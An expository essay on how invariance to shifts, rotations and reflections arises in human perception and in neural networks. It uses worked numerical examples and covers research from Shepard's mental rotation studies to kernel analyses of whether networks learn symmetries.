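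Tolerance for size has limits as well. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* reports that people's sensitivity to natural textures stayed constant across sizes only while the relevant detail was coarse enough to see. It also lists tasks, from reading to detecting symmetry, in which perception is fully or partly scale-invariant. In one object-recognition area of the monkey brain, about a fifth of the cells respond over more than a sixteenfold range of sizes, while about two fifths respond over less than a fourfold range.

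A brain could acquire an approximate group from experience. Linde (2023), in *Does the Brain Infer Invariance Transformations from Graph Symmetries?*, proposes that cells strengthen their connections when they are active together. If shifted or rotated patterns are about equally common in what an animal sees, the network of connections will be nearly the same after a shift or rotation of all its cells. The brain could then apply the transformation to a new letter without having seen that letter transformed. Natural images have the regular correlations between neighbouring edges that the proposal requires, but this does not show that the brain uses them this way. Even in Linde's model the symmetry is inexact, because it breaks at the borders of the visual field and at the largest and smallest scales.

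### Rotation takes time

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler measured how long people take to recognize that two drawings show the same object at different rotations. They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings of solid objects, each object a chain of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, with one rotated from the other by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

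Participants made few errors, but the time they took to answer "same" rose nearly linearly with the angle of rotation. A pair with no rotation took about one second, and each additional 60° took roughly one second more, so a half turn took over four seconds. Times were almost the same whether the experimenters had turned the drawing in the plane of the page or the object in depth. A turn in depth hides some surfaces and reveals others, so participants cannot have been rotating the flat drawing. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people imagine the solid object turning.

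In this experiment, the answer "same" is invariant under rotation, but people take longer to give it when the angle is larger. A program that computed an invariant code for each object and compared the codes should take about as long for large angles as for small ones. The times better fit an equivariant process, in which people keep the object's orientation and change it step by step until the two views match.

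Shepard later found that the kind of transformation people perceive also depends on time. When two views of an object alternate on a screen, viewers see one object moving between them. In a 1984 passage that Corfield reproduces in *invariance*, Shepard wrote that seeing the object turn rigidly takes the most time. If the views alternate faster, people still see one object, but it seems to bend or deform along a shorter path. In Klein's terms, the transformation they see then belongs to a larger group, which preserves less of the object's shape.

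People can make some judgements without mental rotation. Michael Corballis and colleagues found in 1978 that people name rotated letters quickly, and that most angles slow them only slightly. Deciding whether a rotated letter is normal or mirror-reversed takes longer the further it is from upright. Only this second task requires knowing which way the letter faces.

Human perception of faces can be far from rotation-invariant, even though people see faces every day. Robert Yin reported in 1969 that turning pictures upside down harmed memory for faces much more than memory for houses or aeroplanes. This happened even when people both studied and recognised the faces upside down, so the difficulty was not just in matching an upright view to an inverted one. Peter Thompson showed in 1980 that a portrait with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when upright but almost normal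 when the whole picture is inverted. Rotating the picture preserves every distance within it but makes the alteration hard for people to see.

### Unlearning the mirror

People can also lose an invariance. Children who are learning to write often reverse letters, or write their whole name from right to left. Infants also tend to treat a shape and its left–right mirror image as alike, though they distinguish other orientations. This is sensible for most objects, since a cup is the same kind of thing whichever side its handle is on, and an animal is equally dangerous in either profile. But children have to lose this invariance for letters, because *b* and *d* are different letters.

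Felipe Pegado, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked adults who could read and adults who had never learned to judge whether two pictures or strings of symbols were the same, ignoring any mirror reversal. Readers took longer to call mirror images the same than to call identical pairs the same, and this slowdown was much smaller in people who could not read. In related experiments where the task was to notice the reversal, readers did better. Literacy varies with schooling in general, so these comparisons cannot completely separate the effect of reading from that of schooling. Readers of Tamil provide a partial check, because the Tamil script has no pairs of letters that differ only by reflection. Like people who cannot read, those who read only Tamil find mirror images hard to tell apart.

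A reader who ignored every rotation and reflection would also be unable to tell *b* from *q*, *n* from *u* or 6 from 9 out of context, since half a turn changes one into the other. The transformations of a rigid body form an exact group regardless of who is looking, but the set that a person ignores has limits, can take seconds to apply, and changes with what they have learned. For shifts, rotations and reflections, the group therefore describes what can happen to an object more accurately than it describes how a person perceives it.

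### Klein's order as a test

In Klein's sequence of geometries, topological properties survive the most transformations and Euclidean ones the fewest. This ordering suggests another experiment, because if perception is organised in the same way, people should notice topological differences most easily and purely Euclidean ones least easily.

Lin Chen tested the first half of this prediction in 1982. He flashed pairs of figures for a few thousandths of a second, so briefly that people often failed to see whether the two differed. They distinguished a disc from a ring more often than from a square or a triangle. One can bend a disc into a square or a triangle without tearing it, but not into a ring. John Rubin and Nancy Kanwisher objected that the ring also differed from the disc in simpler ways, such as the total amount of light. Chen and colleagues later replaced the disc with an S-shaped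 figure of about the same area as the ring, and people still detected the difference well. This weakens the objection, although figures that differ in topology always differ in some other way too.

James Todd, Chen and Farley Norman tested more of the sequence in 1998. They showed people a wire figure and asked which of two others, seen from a different direction, had the same shape. The wrong choice differed from the right one in its topology, in an affine property such as parallelism, or only in Euclidean measurements. People were fastest and most accurate with topological differences, slower with affine ones, and worst with Euclidean ones. This is Klein's order, and the best support in these experiments for a link between geometry and perception.

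The result is about how easily people see differences, and they do see Euclidean ones if they have time. It does not show that people sort objects by topology. People don't confuse a mug with a ring doughnut, although the two are topologically alike because each has one hole. They also still call a mug a mug after it loses its handle, which changes its topology. The order could arise without any representation of groups. Properties that survive more transformations also survive more changes of viewpoint, so a visual system that relied on whichever properties had proved stable would rank them in roughly the same order.

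### What people cannot tell apart

All these experiments begin with a transformation. An experiment can also begin with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. The oldest examples come from colour matching.

A light can have a different power at each of many wavelengths. In daylight, most people see colour with three types of cone cell, which respond most strongly to long, middle and short wavelengths. Each type adds up the light it absorbs, weighted by its sensitivity, and passes on only the total. Two lights that produce the same three totals look identical. The sensitivities in the first three rows below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The short-wavelength cones hardly respond to any of these lights.

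| Light | Long-wavelength cones | Middle-wavelength cones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of green | 4 | 6 |
| 1 unit of yellow | 6 | 4 |
| 1 unit of red | 4 | 1 |
| 2 units of yellow | 12 | 8 |
| 1 unit of green and 2 of red | 12 | 8 |

The last two rows match, which is why a screen with no yellow light source can show yellow. Replacing two units of yellow with one of green and two of red does not change the cones' responses, and one can repeat or undo the exchange. Mathematically, such exchanges form a group, limited in practice only because no lamp emits a negative amount of light. Colour matching is thus among the human invariances closest to a full group. But this group has no counterpart among the symmetries of physical laws. A prism separates the mixture into green and red but does not split the yellow. The invariance comes from the cones, and someone with only two working cone types accepts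 matches that other people reject.

Away from the centre of gaze, people lose information about shape as well as colour. A letter that is easy to read alone in the corner of the eye becomes hard to identify when other letters are close to it, an effect called crowding. One explanation is that peripheral vision keeps only summary statistics for each region, such as how much texture runs in each direction, and discards exact positions. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli generated scenes that differed in detail but shared such statistics, measured over regions that grew larger towards the edge of view. People who kept their eyes on the centre could not tell two of these scenes apart, even when the outer parts were badly scrambled. Thomas Wallis and colleagues later found that people can often distinguish a scrambled scene from the original photograph. This is a stricter test of the statistics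 than comparing two scrambled scenes, and it shows that they leave out information people use.

Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, extended the method to what people grasp of a scene after looking around. Each of 45 participants viewed photographs freely for 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 fixations (pauses between eye jumps). During a five-second gap, an image generator made a new picture from detailed features of the places the person had looked at and a blurred version of the whole photograph. The participant then saw either the original or the new picture for a fifth of a second and answered "same" or "different".

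Participants accepted 29.4% of the generated pictures as the original. The rate was similar, 27.7%, for pictures based on random fixations, so taking the detail from places the viewer had chosen made little difference to the overall rate. In a second experiment, with ten other people, the generator sometimes received only one kind of information. Viewers accepted 54.5% of pictures made from both the blurred photograph and the detailed features, 45.8% of those made from the blurred photograph alone, and 8.4% of those made from the detailed features alone. The layout of the whole scene evidently mattered more than exact detail at a few points.

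Similarity in meaning, as other networks measured it, was among the best predictors of a "same" answer, but the selected visual features together explained only about 4% of the variation. The experimenters left out photographs with people or printed text, which the generator draws badly.

These scene metamers are much looser than colour matches. A participant may have answered "same" after forgetting a detail that would have been obvious with the pictures side by side. The acceptance rate for pictures made with both kinds of information also nearly doubled between the two experiments, so it depends on who is judging or what other pictures they see. The three cone totals determine exactly which lights match, but nobody has found a set of transformations that turns a photograph into all the pictures that viewers accept in its place.

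## How an invariance gets into a network

It is hard to tell which of a person's invariances come from evolution and which from experience. A network's invariances are easier to trace because its designers know how they built it and what they trained it on. An invariance can come from the design of the layers, from training on copies of the data that an engineer has transformed, or from variation already in the data. An invariance that an engineer chose reflects what the engineer knew about the task, so only an invariance that training produced without an engineer choosing it is evidence about what networks learn.

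### Building it into the layers

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved an early result about such symmetries, the group invariance theorem, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In the simplest case, a perceptron multiplies each part of its input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the input is a strip of four digits, the weights are 0.9, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the threshold is 3.5. The output is "yes" exactly when the digits sum to at least 4, so a cyclic shift never changes it, even though the weights are unequal. The theorem implies that one can replace all four weights with their average, 1, without changing any output. If all four shifts of a strip give totals above the threshold, the average of those totals is also above it, and that average gives every digit the same weight.

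Minsky and Papert used the theorem mainly to show what perceptrons cannot do. A shift-invariant perceptron of this kind can use only the sum of the digits, so it cannot separate (3,1,0,0) from (2,2,0,0). They also showed that a perceptron cannot tell whether a picture has an odd or even number of black pixels unless at least one of the features it weighs depends on the whole picture.

Convolution also treats all positions equally, but it applies its weights to one small window at a time and keeps the results separate. *Machine learning and invariant theory* (Blum-Smith and Villar, 2022) describes the convolutional network as the first neural network explicitly equivariant to a group. The table shows a strip and its shifted copy passing through a small convolutional network. The filter, the set of weights for one window, subtracts each digit's right-hand neighbour from that digit. The last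 digit's right-hand neighbour is the first digit.

| Step | Original strip | Strip shifted by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3,1,0,0) | (0,3,1,0) |
| Convolution | (2,1,0,−3) | (−3,2,1,0) |
| Replace negative numbers with 0 | (2,1,0,0) | (0,2,1,0) |
| Keep only the largest number | 2 | 2 |

The convolution is equivariant because it applies the same rule at every position, so moving the digits moves the results. The next step preserves the equivariance because it treats each number separately. The last step, pooling, discards the position and makes the response invariant. Blum-Smith and Villar add that for pictures whose opposite edges join up, as the ends of the strip do here, every linear map equivariant to shifts is a convolution.

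The same network is not invariant to reversal. The reversed strip (0,0,1,3) gives (0,−1,−2,3), whose largest number is 3 instead of 2. Adding a second filter that subtracts the left neighbour makes the network invariant to reversal. This filter gives (3,−2,−1,0) for the original strip and (−3,0,1,2) for the reversed one. Reversing the strip now reverses both filters' outputs and swaps them, so the largest number across the two is 3 either way.

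Taco Cohen and Max Welling applied this idea to images in 2016. In their group-equivariant networks, each filter has four copies, one for each quarter turn, or eight if the group includes reflections. All the copies share one set of weights. Rotating the image by 90° rotates each of the four resulting maps and moves it to the next place in a cycle. On a standard set of randomly rotated digits, their network made fewer than half the errors of an ordinary convolutional network. Other researchers later extended the method to other groups, including the three-dimensional rotations that matter for molecules. However, Blum-Smith and Villar note that networks made of equivariant linear layers cannot always approximate every continuous equivariant function, whereas ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function.

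These designs returned to an older approach. *Rethink Deep Learning with Invariance in Data Representation* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers before deep learning designed image features by hand to be invariant, while early deep networks typically had only shift equivariance built in. In both cases the engineer chooses the group before training. A convolution with random weights is as equivariant as a trained one, so finding this property in a trained network is not evidence that training produced it.

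### Where the guarantee breaks

Most convolutional networks also pool before the final layers, dividing a layer's output into small blocks and keeping one number from each, which leaves less for later layers to process. Keeping the larger number in each pair turns (2,1,0,0) into (2,0). If the strip moves two places, (0,0,2,1) becomes (0,2), as equivariance requires. But if it moves one place, (0,2,1,0) becomes (2,1), which is not a shift of (2,0). A later layer that adds the two numbers gets 2 for the original strip and 3 for the one shifted by one place, which could change the network's answer.

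Many image networks halve the grid five times, so the guarantee holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, or about one shift in a thousand. In 2018 Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed that moving a photograph by a single pixel could change the label that well-known networks gave it. They pointed out that the networks were designed without regard to the sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing. By this theorem, keeping every second value is safe only if the signal has no detail too fine for the remaining grid. Otherwise that detail reappears as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing.

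Richard Zhang's remedy, published in 2019, was to blur the values before discarding any. In the example, this means taking the larger number of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, then averaging neighbours, and then dropping every second value. The original strip now gives (1.5, 1) and the shifted one (2, 0.5). The individual numbers still differ, but both pairs add up to 2.5. Zhang found that blurring made networks more stable under shifts and slightly more accurate. Azulay and Weiss had judged such blurring to be a partial solution at best.

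### Training on transformed copies

Augmentation means training on transformed copies of the data that keep their original labels. For photographs, the copies are often random crops, mirror images and versions with altered colours. The method works with any network design, but the resulting invariance is approximate. The engineer chooses the transformations, but training determines how well the network's answers stay the same under them, and on which inputs.

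Augmentation can replace much of the benefit of built-in symmetry. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared transformers, the network design behind most language models, with and without built-in symmetry on a task about interacting rigid bodies. The transformers with built-in symmetry, called equivariant, learned from fewer examples, but training the others with augmentation largely closed this gap. The equivariant transformers still performed better at every amount of computation tested, even with unlimited data.

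Self-supervised training applies the same idea without labels. SimCLR, introduced by Ting Chen and colleagues in 2020, makes two random views of each photograph by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. It then adjusts the network to give similar outputs for two views of the same photograph and dissimilar outputs for views of different photographs. Without the second requirement, the network could succeed by giving every picture the same output.

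Chen and colleagues found that with cropping alone, the network could match two crops of the same photograph by their colours, which are usually similar. Distorting the colours prevented this and made the network's features more useful for recognising objects. The engineers had decided that colour should matter less, which suits chairs better than birds or flowers, since colour often helps to tell those apart. The invariance was confined to the network's output. When the views included rotated pictures, a classifier that read the output identified the rotation at about chance level, but one that read an earlier layer was right about two thirds of the time.

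Engineers can also let training select the invariance, but only from options they supply. In *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks* (2022), these options are affine transformations, such as rotations and stretches. Training selects how much of each the network should be invariant to, using a Bayesian measure of how well each choice accounts for the training data. On versions of two standard image collections, the method selected the correct invariance.

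### Variation already in the data

A photograph collection shows cats on the left and right, near and far, in sun and shade, all labelled "cat". A network that labels them all correctly gives the same answer across these changes, though no engineer listed them. The network learns this invariance from data, but people have already filtered that data. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and hold the camera upright. Azulay and Weiss concluded that networks became invariant only for pictures very similar to typical training pictures.

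Chris Olah and colleagues examined the units of an image classifier one by one and reported in 2020 that some formed families that respond to the same feature at different orientations, such as a curve turned by various angles. The weights connecting one family to another were often approximately rotated copies of one another. Nobody had built rotation into the network, but parts of it resembled Cohen and Welling's design. Routine augmentation with mirror images could explain mirrored pairs of units, but not the rotated ones.

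These families are equivariant, since turning the picture makes a different member respond. They are evidence that training can produce a symmetry nobody specified, at least for small features such as curves and edges, which occur at every angle even in upright photographs. They don't show whether a network extends a symmetry to objects it has seen in only a few positions, such as whole chairs.

### Measuring equivariance

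Because learned symmetries are approximate, researchers need to measure how far a network departs from them. In 2022 Nate Gruver and colleagues proposed using the Lie derivative, which is the rate at which equivariance fails as a transformation begins. If g_t shifts or turns the input by a small amount t, and g'_−t undoes the matching change in the response, the Lie derivative at x is the limit of

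(g'_−t f(g_t x) − f(x)) / t

as t approaches zero. For an invariant response there is nothing to undo, so this is simply how fast the response changes. If a shift of a tenth of a pixel lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.79, the rate is about −0.1 per pixel. An exactly equivariant network has a rate of zero at every input.

The measure can be split into contributions from each layer. Gruver and colleagues applied it to hundreds of trained image networks and linked many failures of equivariance to aliasing. Some of the aliasing came from steps that act on each number separately, such as replacing negative numbers with 0, which creates sharp corners that the pixel grid cannot represent. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant, whatever their design. After training, transformers without built-in shift equivariance could be more equivariant than convolutional networks. Training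 therefore contributed much of the symmetry, although the comparison does not separate the effect of augmentation from that of variation already in the photographs.

The Lie derivative also has limits as a test. When measured on ordinary upright photographs, it covers only slight rotations from upright, so a network could score well on rotation and still fail to recognize an upside-down chair. It does not apply to mirror reflections, because a reflection cannot be made in small steps.

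*SEIS* (2026) scores equivariance and invariance separately at each layer. Augmentation with affine transformations kept the deeper layers of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, more equivariant. In a network that compresses a picture and then restores its spatial detail, augmentation raised the invariance score at the narrowest point from about 0.09 to 0.18 and the equivariance score early in the restoring half from about 0.44 to 0.63. Augmentation therefore both removed information about the transformation and made the network represent the transformation more regularly.

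### Whether augmentation teaches a symmetry

A network can classify every rotated copy of an image correctly without processing the copies in the same way internally. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested this in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), using small networks that classified handwritten digits in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. They left out the digit 9 because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6. They trained all the networks on randomly rotated digits. Some networks also had the rotational symmetry built into their first layer, and others had a training penalty for changes in their category scores when a digit was rotated.

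| Network | Accuracy | Change in scores under rotation | Similarity of the pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The third column averages half the squared distance between the scores before and after rotation. This measure is strict, because it would increase if rotation added 5 to every category's score, even though the network's answer and probabilities would stay the same. The last column compares the pixels that most influenced each answer, after turning them back to a common orientation. The augmented network's low value in this column is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the network relied on different parts of a digit at different angles. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that such a network learns separate features for each orientation.

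They then blended the digits with pictures of clothing in increasing proportions. Even a slight blend sharply reduced the augmented network's invariance, while the other two kinds of network stayed nearly invariant. But the penalty lowered accuracy, and it produced invariance to rotation partly by making the networks excessively insensitive to changes in the input generally.

Two theorems seem to contradict this result. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that if an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights is trained on all the transformed copies, its average prediction is exactly equivariant, even on inputs unlike any in training. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the average prediction for a new input depends only on the training labels and on fixed similarities between inputs, and applying the same transformation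 to two inputs doesn't change their similarity.

A simple stand-in for this similarity is to multiply two strips digit by digit and add the results. If the training set consists of the four shifts of (3,1,0,0), the new strip (5,0,0,0) has similarities of 15, 0, 0 and 5 to them. Its shifted copy (0,0,5,0) has similarities of 0, 5, 15 and 0. These are the same numbers in a different order, and the order doesn't affect the prediction because all four training strips have the same label. This argument doesn't require the new strip to resemble the training strips.

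*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) removed the assumption of infinite width. The paper showed that rotating a network's input has the same effect as rotating its weights the other way, provided that the layers permit the symmetry. If any set of random starting weights is as likely as its rotated version, every network in an ideal ensemble has an equally likely counterpart with rotated weights. Training on randomly rotated data preserves this balance. Suppose the rotation is a half turn, and one network gives an upright chair a score of 0.9 and an upside-down chair 0.5. Its counterpart gives them 0.5 and 0.9, so the two networks' average score is 0.7 for either orientation.

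The theorems and the experiments are compatible because the theorems are about the average over all possible starting weights, with augmentation that covers the whole group, while Moskalev and colleagues tested single networks. Gerken and Kessel also found that single networks failed to be invariant away from the training data. They trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid turns by 90°. On random inputs far outside the training range, a single network's predictions varied across the four rotations by about 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

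The average is also equivariant before any training. The theorems therefore show that training preserves a symmetry of the random starting weights, not that any network learns one. But Nordenfors and Flinth found that ensembles of 1,000 networks became more invariant during training even when their starting weights were not symmetric. Their theorem does not explain this result, which suggests that augmentation may also move an ensemble towards the symmetry.

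Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that a single training run can be enough to learn an invariance in networks whose layers only compute weighted sums. When training minimizes squared error, full augmentation has the same best solution as built-in invariance. Training can slow down at other points, but none of them is a false minimum where it could settle. No comparable proof exists for ordinary networks, whose layers are not linear. They might settle on a solution that handles each orientation separately, as Moskalev's networks appeared to do.

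Another approach gets the averaging from a single training run. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions of samples from it. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this average stays equivariant throughout training on augmented data if the starting distribution is symmetric. The proof uses augmentation only to make the training objective symmetric, so it also applies if the original data already contained every transformed copy without anyone knowing. An engineer who didn't know about the symmetry, however, could hardly ensure that the starting distribution had it. The paper also shows that the starting distribution matters less as the amount of data grows.

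Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, call the ensemble theorem "not very informative" for ordinary single networks, because such a network starts from one set of weights, which is rarely symmetric. They averaged the weights a network passes through late in a single training run. This made the network more equivariant on image and molecule classification tasks, and their analysis of very wide networks indicates that the gain is larger than the general improvement in performance would explain. But the analysis assumes that the run is already close to an equivariant solution, and Moskalev and colleagues dispute that augmentation leads an ordinary network to one.

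## Whether a network extends a symmetry to cases it has not seen transformed

With full augmentation, a network sees every training object in every pose. Ordinary experience is less complete. A child, for example, may see toys from all sides but furniture from only a few. One can test for transfer under such conditions by training a network on most classes in every pose, withholding one pose of one class, and testing the network on that pose. If it has learned that turning an object never changes its class, it should classify the withheld pose correctly, since it has seen the object in its other poses.

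### The missing upright digit

Perin and Deny ran this test with handwritten digits. They made eight copies of each picture, rotated in steps of 45°, and then removed every upright example of one digit, such as the 5. The training pictures therefore showed 5s only tilted or upside down, but showed every other digit in all eight poses. They held out a tenth of the remaining pictures as an ordinary test set and used the upright 5s to test transfer. They repeated this for each of the ten digits.

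They trained three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer), a convolutional network, and a small transformer that takes a picture as a set of patches. All three did about as well on the ordinary test pictures as on the training pictures, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Long training was worth testing because a network sometimes fits its training data early and starts to get new cases right only much later, an effect called grokking.

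Adding angles did help. Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually as the steps between poses became smaller, and with enough angles the networks classified it correctly. A network that had learned rotation as a rule should not need closely spaced examples. The gradual improvement suggests that the networks relied on the missing pose's resemblance to others, since an upright 5 looks much more like a 5 tilted by 10° than one tilted by 45°.

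The test is a little unfair for 6 and 9, because each looks like the other upside down. A network trained on upside-down 6s but no upright 9s can be expected to label an upright 9 as a 6, and the same problem arises with the digits swapped. This may exaggerate the failure, but it can't explain why closer spacing between the training angles helped, because the resemblance is the same however many angles there are.

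### Wide networks and similarity

To explain the failure, Perin and Deny used kernel regression, a mathematical simplification of neural networks. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts a new input's label by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a weight. It sets the weights so that the predictions for the training inputs equal their labels.

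A neural network behaves like this when its layers are extremely wide. With so many weights, a tiny change in each is enough to fit the data, so the weights stay close to their random starting values. A training step on one picture also changes the output for other pictures, and the size of that change acts as a measure of similarity. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that, as width goes to infinity, this measure, which they called the neural tangent kernel, stays constant throughout training. In the limit, the average prediction of trained networks is that of kernel regression, with a kernel fixed by the network's design before training starts.

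Gerken and Kessel's theorem about ensembles uses the same limit but reaches a much more favorable conclusion, because it assumes that the training set contains every transformed copy. If one pose is missing, rotating a new input no longer just reorders its similarities to the training inputs, and their argument fails.

### Four pictures

Suppose the training data come from four pictures, a 4 and a 6, each shown upright and upside down. The correct label is +1 for the 4 and −1 for the 6. Arrange the pictures in a circle so that the labels alternate: upright 4, upright 6, upside-down 4, upside-down 6. Let each picture have similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its two neighbours and 0.4 to the picture opposite. The numbers are invented, but they fit Perin and Deny's remark that an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

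Now remove the upright 4. To give the other three pictures their correct labels, kernel regression needs a weight of about −1.67 for each 6 and 2.67 for the upside-down 4. Its prediction for the missing picture is

0.5 × (−1.67) + 0.4 × 2.67 + 0.5 × (−1.67) ≈ −0.6.

The correct label is +1, so the error is 1.6, and the system classifies the 4 as a 6.

A general formula for this error uses the table K of similarities, which has one row and one column per picture. Because the pictures are arranged in a circle, each row is the previous one shifted by one place. For certain wave patterns, multiplying K by the pattern returns the same pattern scaled by a number, its eigenvalue. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has the highest frequency, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.4. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2.4, and the two patterns in between, (1, 0, −1, 0) and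 (0, 1, 0, −1), both have 0.6.

Let t be the list of correct labels, e a list with 1 for the missing picture and 0 for the others, and ε the error. The predictions are correct except at the missing picture, so they are t − εe. They also equal K times the list of weights, so the weights are K⁻¹(t − εe), where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the table K. Because the missing picture wasn't in the training set, its weight is zero. Its entry in K⁻¹t therefore equals ε times its diagonal entry in K⁻¹.

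Both quantities are easy to find. The labels t are the alternating pattern, so K⁻¹ simply divides them by that pattern's eigenvalue, and the entry is 1/0.4. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all the same because every picture has the same place in the circle, and they equal the mean of the inverse eigenvalues. Hence

ε = (1/λ_N) / (mean of 1/λ over all patterns),

where λ_N is the eigenvalue of the highest frequency. Perin and Deny obtain this formula by a longer geometric argument, for any even number of pictures in the circle, and extend it to all finite groups. In the example, 1/0.4 is 2.5, the mean of the four inverse eigenvalues is 1.5625, and the ratio is 1.6, as before.

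The next table varies the similarities.

| Similarity to each neighbour | Similarity to the picture opposite | Eigenvalues | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.43 | +0.57 |

The system classifies the missing picture correctly in the second row, where the 4 looks less like the 6s, and in the third, where the two poses of each digit look more alike, as neighbouring poses do when the angles are closely spaced. But the half turn is a symmetry of the labels in all three rows. A system that used it would rotate the missing picture by half a turn, match it to the upside-down 4 and label it +1 every time.

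The kernel's prediction depends only on how similar the pictures are to one another. If the two 4s have similarity 0.4, the prediction becomes negative once the similarity to each 6 exceeds about 0.31. At 0.35, the missing 4 is still more similar to its upside-down copy than to either 6, but the two 6s together outweigh that copy. A correct prediction on a missing pose is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the symmetry, because the classes may just have been far enough apart or the poses close enough together.

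Many experiments have found that networks prefer simple solutions. According to Perin and Deny, those experiments usually define a simple solution as a smooth one, which gives similar answers to similar inputs. An upside-down digit can be far from the upright one in pixels, so a preference for smoothness doesn't favour giving them the same label, even though "turning doesn't matter" looks like a very simple rule.

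### How far the theory reaches

With real digits, an upright 4 is more similar to some poses of a 6 than to others, so the similarity table lacks the regular structure the formula needs. Perin and Deny impose this structure by averaging the similarities along each diagonal of the table, and they acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance. They also average the errors from removing a pose of either digit.

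For random pairs of digits in eight poses, the errors the formula predicted still closely tracked those of exact kernel regression, which doesn't use the averaged table, and roughly matched those of ordinary finite networks. For multilayer perceptrons, both parts of the formula also reflected visible properties of the images. The highest-frequency eigenvalue grew with the distance between the average pictures of the two digits, and the mean inverse eigenvalue grew as the poses of each digit became more tightly packed.

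With 13 examples of each digit, the formula no longer predicted the size of the error correctly, though it still distinguished harder pairs of digits from easier ones. A version adapted to all ten digits predicted that accuracy on the missing pose would rise gradually with the number of angles, and a trained network's accuracy also rose gradually. Neither the predicted nor the actual accuracy showed the sudden jump one would expect if the network had discovered the rule.

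Convolution helps a network handle shifts missing from its training data only if the later layers preserve that benefit. If the last layer gives each position its own weights, the network can fail on such a shift even though its earlier layers are equivariant to shifts. An engineer can build in the invariance with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions before the last layer. The last layer then receives the same input for a shifted digit as for the original, so the error is zero.

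But global pooling also produced remarkably low errors on missing rotations, although nobody had designed it for them. The formula fits these networks worst. Perin and Deny have no complete explanation, but they suspect that rotated copies of a digit share small local fragments, which pooling picks up wherever they occur. A version with non-overlapping filters misclassified some pairs. Many standard networks for photographs end in global pooling, so the theory is least reliable for a widely used design.

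The assumption of a fixed kernel is another weakness. In 2020 Stanislav Fort and colleagues found that the kernels of ordinary networks change quickly during the first passes through the data, in ways that suit the task. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that were not built in, but say they cannot rule out such learning when the kernel changes. They tested only supervised training, in which every picture has a label, and left open what effect self-supervised training on rotated views would have if it came first. Their evidence supports the conclusion for fairly small networks trained on labelled digits, but the conclusion is a conjecture for large networks trained in other ways.

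Experiments with other images have given mixed results. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested networks trained on collections with many examples of some classes and few of others. Changes such as different lighting or backgrounds affect all classes alike, but the networks were much less invariant to them on the small classes, even when training compensated for the imbalance. However, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found that networks did extend rotations in the picture plane to objects they had seen in only some orientations, and did so more strongly the more objects they had seen in all orientations.

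### A kernel that changes

A kernel that adapts to the data can extend a symmetry even when nearness doesn't help. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied addition on a clock with 61 hours, where 40 + 30 makes 9. Swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged, and so does adding 1 to the first while subtracting 1 from the second. These operations generate a group of 122 transformations that can turn any sum into any other with the same answer.

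The system built by Tomàs and colleagues first fits a kernel regression. It then measures which changes in the input most affect the predictions, adjusts the kernel to emphasise those changes, and repeats. Trained on a random half of the 3,721 possible sums, it got all the others right. Nearness in the original kernel cannot explain this, because the system codes each number as a separate item, and two different sums with the same answer never have the same first number or the same second number. They are therefore as far apart in that kernel as two sums can be. The adjusted kernel also contained patterns matching the transformations of the group.

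When the researchers trained the same system on a much larger set that left out only the doubles, such as 7 + 7, it got none of the doubles right. Moving one randomly chosen sum from the training set to the test set raised accuracy to 98% with one type of kernel. With another type, accuracy reached 91% only after they moved 200 sums. Moving sums together with their swapped partners, such as 3 + 5 with 5 + 3, made no difference.

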